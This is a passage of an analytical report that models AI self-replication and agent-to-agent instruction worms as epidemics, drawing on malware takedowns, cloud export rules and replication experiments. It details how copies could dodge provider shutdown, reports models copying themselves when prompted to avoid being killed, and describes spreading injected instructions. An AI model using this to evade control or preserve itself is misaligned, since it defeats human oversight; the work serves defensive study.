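Unlike the patching curves, Conficker's decline did not slow noticeably over the years. Conficker lasted because removal was slow throughout. Machines left infected were also exposed to other malware that could use the same weaknesses. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet of the time, also appeared in the Conficker logs, or 6% when comparing addresses day by day.

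### Takedowns remove control more often than infections

Defenders controlled most of the domains that Conficker used to get instructions by early 2009, but infections in most countries did not peak until around the end of 2010. Sinkholing these domains cut the attackers off from the infected machines but did not clean them, and the worm could keep copying itself without instructions. Two small mistakes in March 2009 also let the attackers reach part of the botnet and install a version that was harder to block.

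In January 2021, police took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that spread mainly by email. They used the servers to send infected machines an update that deleted the malware in April. Emotet's operators began rebuilding the botnet that November.

In the model, a cleanup is a one-time drop in the number of infected machines. It doesn't change R unless it also patches the machines or stops whoever is infecting them. In the earlier illustration with β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1 a day, an outbreak that loses 90% of its infected hosts early on returns to its former size in ln 10/0.3 ≈ 8 days. Repeated cleanups of that size would stop the growth only if they happened about every eight days or more often.

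A similar rebound followed a takedown in May 2025, when Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Before that, Microsoft had counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in two months. By July, attacks had returned to nearly their usual level, according to the security company Trend Micro. Lumma does not copy itself, so its recovery depended on its operators and customers finding new victims.

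Removal from a central service can be much faster, but it clears only part of the infection. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, by using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages. GitHub, which runs the registry, removed more than 500 compromised packages. Calculating a removal rate would also require knowing how long each infected version stayed available. Deleting a package does not clean the computers that have already installed it or cancel the credentials stolen from them. A new version of the worm spread through npm that November.

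### Why one average hides the remainder

When hosts differ in how long they stay infected, R depends on the average lifetime, and a few slow hosts can dominate that average. Suppose that owners clean 90% of hosts after two days on average and the other 10% after 200 days, and that new infections land on both kinds in proportion to their numbers. The average lifetime is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8 days.

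Half of all infections end within 1.6 days. Converting that half-life into a constant removal rate δ would give an average lifetime of 2.3 days. If each infected host causes 0.1 new infections a day, the R calculated from the half-life is 0.23, but the true value is 2.18. A defender who relied on the half-life would expect the infection to die out quickly, when it actually doubles about every 97 days. Once growth is steady, about 82% of the infected machines are those that are slow to be patched, cleaned or shut down.

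Cleaning the fast hosts sooner does little to lower R here. Doing so in one day instead of two lowers R only to 2.09, while cutting the average cleaning time for the slow hosts from 200 days to 80 lowers it to 0.98.

Machines that are slow to be patched, cleaned or shut down affect the spread less if they are hard to reach or cause few infections, for example because they are usually switched off, and more if they are busy servers that nobody maintains. Patching records alone are not enough to tell which case applies, since they rarely show how many other machines each one contacts.

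### Accounts with cloud and AI companies

Closing an account can remove an AI agent that depends on it, but no cloud or AI company appears to have published how long abusive accounts stay active before suspension. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI describe accounts they have banned, but these reports leave out accounts that nobody has caught, just as a median of closed patching records leaves out cases that are still open. Researchers who model the spread of instructions between agents therefore have to assume a removal rate or set one in the experiment.

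A useful measurement of account lifetime would start when the abuse starts. If a company closes accounts within an hour of a report, but reports take 30 days on average to arrive, the average lifetime is about 30 days. An agent that opened one new working account every ten days would have an R of about 3.

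## Protecting the most connected nodes, and controlling access to compute

Since owners patch and clean slowly, it matters which hosts defenders protect first. Choosing at random gives a baseline. If a fraction g of hosts is immune, R falls to R(1 − g), so growth stops when

g > 1 − 1/R.

Half of all hosts must be immune at R = 2, and 95% at R = 20.

On an uneven network with random links, R is (β/δ)·⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, and the condition becomes

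g > 1 − (δ/β)·⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

In a scale-free network with an exponent of 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so the required fraction approaches 1. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated this at β/δ = 0.25 in *Immunization of complex networks* (2002). When nodes had similar degrees, the infection disappeared once about 38.5% were immune, close to the predicted 36%. In a scale-free network with an exponent of 3, they found no fraction below 1 that would always be enough. The required fraction rises slowly with network size, though. The finite-size thresholds given earlier for this exponent imply 71% for 10,000 nodes, 81% for a million and 86% for 100 million.

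### Protecting the hubs

Immunizing the best-connected nodes first takes the largest terms out of ⟨k²⟩. It also takes away the links that other nodes had to them. If a fraction p of all link ends belongs to protected nodes, each remaining link survives with probability 1 − p, and the threshold becomes

β/δ = 1/[(1 − p)·⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ + p],

with both averages taken over the unprotected nodes, using their original degrees. In the example network with 1% hubs, the hubs hold half of all link ends, and every other node has degree 4. Protecting the hubs therefore raises the threshold from about 0.005 to 1/(0.5 × 4 + 0.5) = 0.4.

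The gain is smaller in a scale-free network, which has no clear division between hubs and other nodes. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations, the infection died out once the top 16% of nodes were immune. Their approximate formula for this share, g ≈ e^(−2δ/(mβ)), gives only 7% when the smallest degree m is 3, so it is a poor guide to how many nodes need protection at this infection rate. In their simulations on a map of 6,313 Internet domains, protecting a random 25% cut the infection by less than half, while protecting only the best-connected domains, a very small share of the total, ended it.

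Dezső and Barabási, in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* (2002), asked whether defenders need to identify the hubs correctly. They studied cures that give no lasting immunity, and assumed that a node with k links is cured at the rate δk^h, where h measures the bias towards hubs. At h = 0.5, a node with 100 times as many links is cured ten times as fast. Repeating the degree-based calculation with this removal rate gives a threshold of

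β/δ = ⟨k⟩/⟨k^(2−h)⟩.

For an exponent of 3, the threshold equals h·m^(h−1), which is above zero for any positive h, and simulations on 10,000 nodes agreed closely. Dezső and Barabási concluded that even a weak bias restores a threshold, but this depends on the exponent. For an exponent α between 2 and 3, the average in the denominator stays finite only if h is above 3 − α. For Internet domains, where the measured α is about 2.2, h would have to exceed 0.8, which is a strong bias. Part of the benefit also comes from curing every node with more than one link faster.

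### Finding hubs without a map

Defenders rarely have a map of the network. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes a method that doesn't need one, called acquaintance immunization. Defenders pick a node at random, pick one of its neighbours at random, and protect that neighbour. A node with k links is chosen with probability proportional to k, so the method often protects hubs without anyone having to count their links.

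In the example network, half of the answers name a hub. If defenders ask 10% of the nodes, each hub is named about five times on average, and the chance of missing it is e^(−5), or 0.7%. They also protect about 5% of ordinary nodes by accident. The same degree-based formula gives these approximate thresholds:

| Nodes protected in the example network | Share of all nodes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
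| None | 0% | 0.005 |
| Chosen at random | 6% | 0.005 |
| Nine hubs in ten | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| All hubs | 1% | 0.40 |
| Neighbours named by 10% of nodes | 6% | 0.27 |

Failing to protect one hub in ten lowers the epidemic threshold to about a ninth of what it would be with every hub protected. Asking randomly chosen nodes to name a neighbour, and then protecting those neighbours, gives a much higher threshold than that and doesn't require a list of hubs.

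For scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues calculated that protecting about 25% of nodes, chosen by asking random nodes to name a neighbour, would stop even an infection that always passes along every link. Protecting nodes at random would require nearly 100%. At an exponent of 2.5, the number of questions is 81% of the number of nodes, or about 40% if each node names more than one neighbour. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that following a random path from node to node and protecting the nodes it visits works equally well. This may be easier for software.

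Protecting the most connected nodes can help even in networks that are not scale-free. *Epidemic Profiles and Defense of Scale-Free Networks* (Briesemeister, Lincoln and Porras, 2003) cites a study of university address books by Newman and colleagues, in which removing up to 10% of users, starting with those who had the largest address books, made outbreaks significantly smaller.

Protecting the most connected nodes helps much less if they are no more infectious than other nodes. In *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity*, immunizing the best-connected 0.1% of nodes sharply slowed an infection that spread along every link at the same rate, but made little difference when all nodes were equally infectious. An AI agent that can make only a limited number of attempts to spread each day is closer to the case of equal infectiousness.

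### The Conficker Working Group

In the best-documented attempt to control a replicator at a central point, researchers targeted domain names instead of hosts. Machines infected with the first version of the Conficker worm computed a list of 250 domain names each day and contacted them for instructions. The researchers worked out the algorithm, so they could register the names before the worm's author did.

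Those fighting the Conficker worm knew that registering a botnet's domains could fail to stop it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes an earlier attempt against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. The security company FireEye registered Srizbi's domains for about two weeks, then ran short of money, and the botnet's operators regained control. The Conficker effort began in much the same way, with a small firm, Support Intelligence, paying to register 500 names a day. In February 2009 the registries, which run domain endings such as .com, agreed to block the names themselves. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) calls their help vital because it was faster and far cheaper than buying names one by one.

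Conficker's author responded within weeks. A new version generated 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, and each infected machine tried 500 of the names. If defenders missed a single name, about 1% of these machines would try it that day. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), the defenders sent every registry operator a list of names for the next several months and checked automatically that each was blocked. Some national registries refused to act without a court order. In *Conficker Summary and Review*, a report for ICANN, which coordinates domain names, Piscitello (2010) concluded that blocking "does not scale".

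The group's main success, according to its members, was keeping the author from using most of the botnet. But nearly a million machines received the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one machine to another, and in April 2009 an update put fake anti-virus software on some of them. The number of machines with the new version then fell, from over a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* quotes the group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, as saying "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died". A year after the worm first appeared, between five and 13 million computers still had one of the older versions.

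Blocking left β and δ almost unchanged, since the worm could spread without instructions. The first version relied on an outside website for a file that matches Internet addresses to places. Researchers cut off access to the file, which may have slowed the worm, according to the security company Symantec. Any resulting drop in β would have been temporary, because the second version, released just over five weeks after the first, carried its own copy.

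### Suppliers that AI copies depend on

An AI agent needs more from others than Conficker did. It has to run somewhere, and its model has to run too, for as long as the agent is active. Several kinds of company could therefore refuse service to many copies at once:

| Supplier | What closing it off does | What a copy could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Ends copies running there and prevents new ones | Another provider, a stolen account or a hijacked machine |
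| Company that offers a model as an online service | Ends every copy that relies on the closed accounts | An open-weight model |
| Website that hosts model parameters | Prevents some new copies; running copies continue | Parameters passed on by an existing copy |
| Payment service | Prevents new rentals and ends old ones when credit runs out | Another means of payment, or hardware that it need not rent |

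The cloud market is concentrated. According to Synergy Research Group estimates in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure from July to September 2026, Microsoft had 19% and Google had 16%. Their combined share was 61%, slightly less than the 63% that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave for a year earlier. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX/xAI at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each, for a total of 76% among eight companies. These are shares of all cloud spending, and AI services make up only about a third of it. Some of the fastest growth is among smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

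### What providers must know about their customers

Refusing service to a replicator requires knowing who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule it put into force on 19 November 2026 is narrower. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip export restrictions by renting the chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

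Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from restricted countries, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Because the rule also covers services sold through intermediaries, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export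 Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that companies may need to know who their customers' customers are.

This would do little against a small population of AI copies. An agent that rented a few chips in the name of a company from an unrestricted country would be far below the limit and outside the rule anyway. The rule does give data centres a reason to collect information that could later help trace such an agent, and it shows that the United States can influence foreign providers through their supply of chips. The rule also withdrew an export control on the parameters of advanced AI models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the government had already said it would not enforce the regulation containing that control.

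### Why a supplier is not a hub

Protecting a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft would not bring the same large gain as protecting a hub. A hub's degree enters the threshold squared because the hub both catches and transmits the infection, whereas a cloud provider does not transmit anything. A copy that runs on Amazon's machines can start another on Google's or in somebody's office, and copies can still spread between those two places after Amazon's accounts are closed.

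A supplier's share of the market therefore counts only once. Suppose that suppliers with a share c of all capacity exclude a replicator perfectly, that copies would otherwise have used suppliers in proportion to their size, and that a fraction x of the blocked copies find a place elsewhere. Then R falls to

R·[1 − c(1 − x)].

If no copies switch providers, exclusion by Amazon alone lowers R by 26%. This raises the threshold by a factor of 1.35, compared with a factor of about 80 from protecting the hubs in the example network. Exclusion by the three largest providers would stop a population with R below 2.6, and exclusion by all eight companies would stop one with R below 4.2. If half of the blocked copies found capacity elsewhere, these limits would fall to 1.4 and 1.6.

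A provider can shut down every copy on its machines, whereas patching a hub leaves its infected neighbours infected. The extreme case is an agent that can use only one company's closed model, where c = 1 and x = 0, provided that the company can recognize the copies.

### How much would leak

Open-weight models remove that dependence, and there are ways around each of the remaining controls. A stolen account passes an identity check because its real owner has already passed it. People who own their chips don't need a provider's permission to use them. A replicator may need only a few machines that can run its model, since smaller infected devices can use the model on one of them, as in Guan and colleagues' worm. Foreign providers may also act slowly or not at all, like the registries that wanted a court order.

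Self-copying software can spread even when only a few providers are slow to shut it down, if enough new copies are placed with those providers. In a hypothetical example, each copy starts 0.1 new copies a day. Providers with 95% of capacity shut copies down after two days on average, and providers with the other 5% take 30 days. If copies are spread in proportion to capacity, their average lifetime is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 days, and R is 0.1 × 3.4 = 0.34. If all new copies are placed with the slow providers, R is 0.1 × 30 = 3, and the population grows regardless of the faster providers' market share.

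Tighter checks at the large companies would still limit how large the population can become, because the slow providers will eventually run out of capacity to rent. This is the better argument for control. Agents also need computing power continuously, whereas a machine infected with Conficker could wait months for instructions. Eight companies are also easier to coordinate than 110 registries. Control does not have to be complete, because at R = 1.3, blocking 23% of new copies is enough to stop growth if those copies are not replaced. But in the example with slow providers, tighter checks at the large companies would not bring R below 1. To do that, the slow providers would have to cut the average lifetime of a copy from 30 days to less than ten.

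## Experiments in which AI agents copy themselves to other machines

Laboratory experiments with AI agents have mostly measured the chance that an attempt to spread succeeds. That isn't enough to calculate R, because the researchers chose the targets and nobody removed the copies.

### Tests in 2025

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues released in 2025, splits replication into four areas: obtaining resources, extracting a model's parameters, installing them on new computers and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: on 15 of 20 families of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a lenient standard, since independent attempts with a 7% chance each would meet it. The agent also never had to complete all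 the steps in a row, which would be harder, since four independent steps that each succeed half the time all succeed only about 6% of the time.

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could make a complete copy of themselves. According to ChinaTechNews' *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". This is a count of models, not a success rate per attempt. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate at installing a copy when the agent already had access to the target. That rate is only one part of the infection rate β.

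An agent that never tries to copy itself has an infection rate of zero, however capable it is. The success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts. In another 2025 study, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a group of computers. How often agents try evidently depends on the situation as well as the model.

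### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues at the research organization Palisade combined the break-in and the copying in one test. They gave an agent the name of a target machine that had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. A run counted as a success if a model on the target machine was answering requests by the end.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
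|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% to 81% within a year came from the steps after breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the model's files in only eight and got the copy working in two. Opus 4.6 took full control in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse. The targets were so easy to break into that the test could not have detected an improvement in hacking.

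The Claude and GPT agents installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because they have no access to their own parameters. In a next-generation matrix with Claude and Qwen as separate types, both can produce copies of Qwen but neither can produce copies of Claude, so R depends only on how well Qwen copies itself.

### One copy, a chain and a growing population

To test whether copies could copy themselves again, Air and colleagues saved a successful Qwen copy and set it to attack a new machine. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first machine, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The machines had different flaws, so the decline doesn't prove that later copies were less capable. The later copies took control of their targets more often than the original did, but failed more often during installation. With one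 attempt at each stage, all three stages would succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The test shows that a copy can produce another working copy, but not that R was above 1, because each copy had only one machine to attack and so could produce at most one successor. If each copy made one attempt with a 33% chance of success, one chain in 27 would get that far, even though every chain would eventually die out.

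At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need to make more than three attempts on average for R to exceed 1. At 6%, it would need about 16. If copies would receive the same prompts, the success rate across all runs is the more relevant figure, because a copy that refuses to attack produces no further copies.

### Why 13,000 copies is an upper bound

The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade extrapolates from its measured success rates and copying times. Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so suppose that every copy makes one attempt each 45 minutes and that 81% succeed. The population then multiplies by 1.81 in each round, and after 16 rounds it is

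1.81^16 ≈ 13,000.

After another six hours it would be 1.5 million. Palisade calls the result an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Each new copy would need a vulnerable server with enough disk space and graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models). Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two high-end GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

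The calculation also assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus, but in the experiment the copies were Qwen. If one Opus agent keeps installing Qwen with an 81% success rate, and the Qwen copies spread at the same pace with a 19% success rate, there are about 65 copies after twelve hours.

Removal would matter less over such a short period. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and this population would have run out of targets long before then.

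### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues built an AI worm that had to find its own targets within a closed network of 33 virtual machines. In 15 seven-day runs, it took administrator control of an average of 23.1 machines and placed working copies on an average of 20.4. It produced up to seven generations of copies. The worm gained control in 44% of attempts and installed a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled, so about 39% of attempts led to a new copy.

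Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine. There was no antivirus or other active defence, and nobody removed a copy during the runs. Guan and colleagues argue that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines, but these runs did not test that. With a removal rate of zero, any infection rate above zero lets a worm keep spreading, so the experiment could not find a threshold.

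R also cannot be determined from the record of which copy produced which. The original agent and its 20.4 copies together produced 20.4 copies, or 0.95 each. This average is always just below 1 in a closed record that starts with one agent, however infectious the worm is.

The number of copies at first rose roughly linearly, and the worm took about five days to reach half of the network. This gives a rough estimate for β of 0.36 new copies per infected machine per day. At that rate, copies would have to last more than 2.8 days on average for R to exceed 1. β could be higher early in a large, equally vulnerable network, because the copies in this experiment soon had fewer machines left to infect. It would probably be lower in an ordinary network, where most machines are secure.

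Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, called the worm "self-sustaining" because it can run its model on stolen GPUs, which the smaller infected devices also rely on. In the 15 main runs, however, the researchers supplied a shared pool of GPUs for all the copies. In a separate test, the worm set up its model and a new copy on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. No run combined the two setups, so the experiments don't show whether captured GPUs could have provided enough computing power for the whole network. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster.

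### Household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported tests of whether models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could spread through poorly secured household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that these models could complete the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the sequence in a simplified test, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the test an "upper bound on real-world success", because the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into.

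GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on each of the eight machines. The machines therefore did not hold systems that could spread by themselves, and shutting down the server would presumably have ended the spread.

In another test, Anthropic linked 15 television boxes and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. If each attempt to infect a device took 300 requests to the model at 500 tokens per request, one attempt would last four and a half days. At the Toronto worm's 39% success rate, capturing another 15 boxes would take nearly six months. Anthropic expected such a replicator to double within days, which would require much shorter attempts or faster devices.

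### How R changes with target density and lifetime

Three quantities are missing from these experiments: the share of machines in the wild that a copy could infect, the time until defenders remove it, and the share of copies that can copy again. Their combined effect is easy to calculate. Let d be the share of examined machines that are suitable targets. A copy then examines 1/d machines for each suitable one it finds. If it takes t₁ hours to examine a machine and t₂ hours to attack a suitable one, each attack costs t₁/d + t₂ hours in total. For a mean lifetime of L hours,

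R = pcL/(t₁/d + t₂),

where p is the chance that an attack produces a working copy and c is the share of those copies that can copy again. The table uses p = 0.4, close to the rate for the Toronto worm. The other values are invented: c = 0.5, six minutes to examine a machine and five hours to attack one.

| Suitable targets | R if copies last 1 day | R if copies last 10 days | R if copies last 100 days | Lifetime at which R = 1 |
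|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.94 | 9.4 | 94 | 1.1 days |
| 10% | 0.80 | 8.0 | 80 | 1.3 days |
| 1% | 0.32 | 3.2 | 32 | 3.1 days |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 22 days |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 209 days |

R is proportional to a copy's lifetime but not to target density. If every machine is suitable, making nine in ten unsuitable lowers R by only 15%, because a copy spends most of its time attacking. When targets are already rare, the same proportional reduction lowers R almost tenfold, because a copy spends most of its time searching. An R measured on a laboratory network where every machine is vulnerable could therefore be nearly right for a network with 10% suitable targets, but about 200 times too high for one with 0.01%.

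Search speed can matter as much as the number of targets. If an ordinary scanning program examined each machine in one second instead of six minutes, R in the last row would rise from 0.05 to about 6 for copies that last ten days.

Ordinary malware has lasted from days to years before owners cleaned it up, but a copied AI model may be easier to notice. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine at organizations that work with AI. Those organizations are also the most likely to have suitable GPUs, so copies might last longest on the networks best equipped to run them.

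### Reports from outside the laboratory

Coverage of Anthropic's tests in mid-October 2026 describes no self-sustaining population of AI copies on the Internet. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* states that the results do not mean an AI system has already spread there by itself. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that R is below 1, since the number of agents that have tried to copy themselves is unknown and a small, slow population might go unnoticed.

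Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast covers what the models can do, but not how many suitable devices they would find or how long they would last. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the warning contains "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University considers the scenario worth studying but says nobody yet knows how likely it is.

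## Experiments in which instructions spread between AI agents

A self-forwarding instruction can spread to any running agent that reads other agents' output, whereas a copied model needs a machine with enough disk space and processing power to run it. The instruction may be a message, an image or a file. It changes what the agent does, including what it passes on, without changing the model's parameters. The infection rate β therefore depends on how often agents read each other's output and how often they follow the instructions in it.

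An agent keeps running after the instruction is erased from its memory, and can catch it again, as in the SIS model. A file that contains the instruction can also keep infecting agents after the agent that wrote the file has lost the instruction.

### A threshold for chatting agents

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents that all ran the same image-reading model. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair asked a question and showed the other an image from its memory. If the image was infectious, the second agent stored it with probability p and could show it to others later. An agent asks the question in half of its chats, so β is p/2 per round, and

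di/dt = (p/2)·i(1 − i) − δi.

This is the ordinary SIS equation with R = p/(2δ), where p is the probability that a chat transmits the image and δ is the probability that an agent loses it in a given round. The infection spreads if p is more than twice δ, and the infected share of agents then settles at 1 − 2δ/p. If p is 80%, the infection dies out only if δ is at least 40%. In the simulation, each agent's memory held a fixed number of images and new ones pushed out the oldest, so a longer memory meant a lower δ.

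The image spread from one infected agent to nearly all of the million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues calculate that reaching a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds, because the time grows with the logarithm of the population. That figure comes from the continuous equation. The number of infected agents can actually grow by at most half in each round, so a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds. Gu and colleagues leave open how to build a practical defence that keeps p below 2δ.

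### Two ratios from the same worm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured transmission in 2,250 trials on an isolated test system. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents. A trial succeeded if the target agent stored the instruction, carried out its harmful task after a restart and passed the instruction on. Success rates for the five models tested ranged from 0.40 to 0.84.

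The researchers projected an epidemic by assuming that each infected agent contacts five others per "interaction cycle". They multiplied this by the success rates to get 2.0 to 4.2, which they call the reproduction number. But this is β, the number of new infections each infected agent causes per cycle, rather than R. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle (δ = 0.05), an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, and R = β/δ is 40 to 84.

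The paper also gives an SIS ratio of 21 to 32 for the same 5% clean-up. This ratio does include removal, but it first converts both numbers into continuous rates:

ln(1 + β) / [−ln(1 − δ)].

With β = 2 and no clean-up, the number of infected agents triples each cycle. As with Code Red's hourly growth, this corresponds to a lower continuous rate, here ln 3 = 1.10. Cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.051, and the ratio of the two rates is about 21. The values 2, 21 and 40 all describe the same model of the same agents.

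Any of these ratios above 2 or so sounds alarming, but Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that clean-up frequency alone cannot prevent widespread infection. They tried two levels of clean-up. At 50% per cycle, their equations settle with 37% to 58% of agents infected. The same equations also give a level that would be enough. Growth stops when (1 + β)(1 − δ) is no more than 1, or

δ ≥ β/(1 + β).

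That is 67% per cycle for β = 2.0 and 81% for β = 4.2. In one of the paper's own curves, for agents with a single contact per cycle, the spread dies out at 50%.

Whether owners could clean that fast depends on the length of a cycle, which the model doesn't specify. If a cycle lasts a day, infections would have to last less than 22 hours on average for β = 2.0 and less than 15 hours for β = 4.2. If it lasts a minute, the limits are 55 and 36 seconds. The result also depends on whether clean-up catches agents infected in the same cycle, as in the formula. If new infections always escape the first check, each infected agent infects at least two others before anyone cleans it, and even a perfect check once per cycle cannot stop the growth. The paper's conclusion would hold in that case, but its equations don't describe it.

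The measured rates only partly fit the epidemic model. They understate spread because they exclude agents that passed the instruction on without carrying out the harmful task. With Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant language model, the target passed the instruction on in 55% of trials, but only 40% of trials counted as successes. Each trial also allowed up to three attempts, which raised the rates. Counting only first attempts, which succeeded in 22% to 62% of trials, would lower β to between 1.1 and 3.1.

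The five contacts are a larger source of uncertainty, because the projection assumes they are new in every cycle. An agent that kept the same five neighbours throughout could cause at most five first infections, not 21.

Blocking transmission can stop the spread without any clean-up of infected agents. An OpenClaw setting that discards an agent's changes to its own files reduced successful infections to zero. None of the 50 backups and active deployments that Zhang and colleagues found online used this setting.

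### Counting who infected whom

*Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates R from traced infections instead of assumed contacts. The researchers simulated groups of 30 people, each with an AI assistant that had a private memory. The assistants read and wrote files that their users exchanged, but never communicated directly. Three assistants in each group started with an infected file. The researchers ran three groups with each of four models, for 51 to 55 time steps. They attributed each infection to the last file the assistant had read that was an original infected file or came from an infected assistant.

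| Model | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16 to 30 | Dispersion k | Share of assistants reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | above 1,000 | 60% to 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 77% to 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 90% to 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 90% to 100% |

For all four models together, early R was 1.66 and k was 0.79. Just over half of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of transmissions. The estimates rest on only 19 to 30 early infections per model, so a single assistant can change them. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would be about 1.4.

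The later values are below 1 because uninfected assistants were running out and those infected later had less time to infect others. Nobody removed any infections, and the assistants' memories kept the instruction almost without loss, so δ was close to zero and the experiment could not locate a threshold. The groups were also too small for a large R to be measured. By step 15, 103 assistants were infected across the 12 runs, and only 324 had started without an infected file, so early R could hardly have exceeded 3, however infectious the instruction was.

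The median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was nine or ten steps, depending on the model. This mostly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant a task. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, because assistants seldom came across infected files. Over a whole run, an average of 3.6 other assistants read something a given assistant had written, whereas the *AgentWorm* projection assumes five new contacts in every cycle.

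Some files kept spreading the infection long after their authors had finished with them. One file, written at step 5, directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those infections and the ones that followed from them made up 22 of the 30 infections in its group. Wiping the author's memory would not have stopped this. A next-generation matrix for such a system would need to include files as a second type of host, with their own removal rate.

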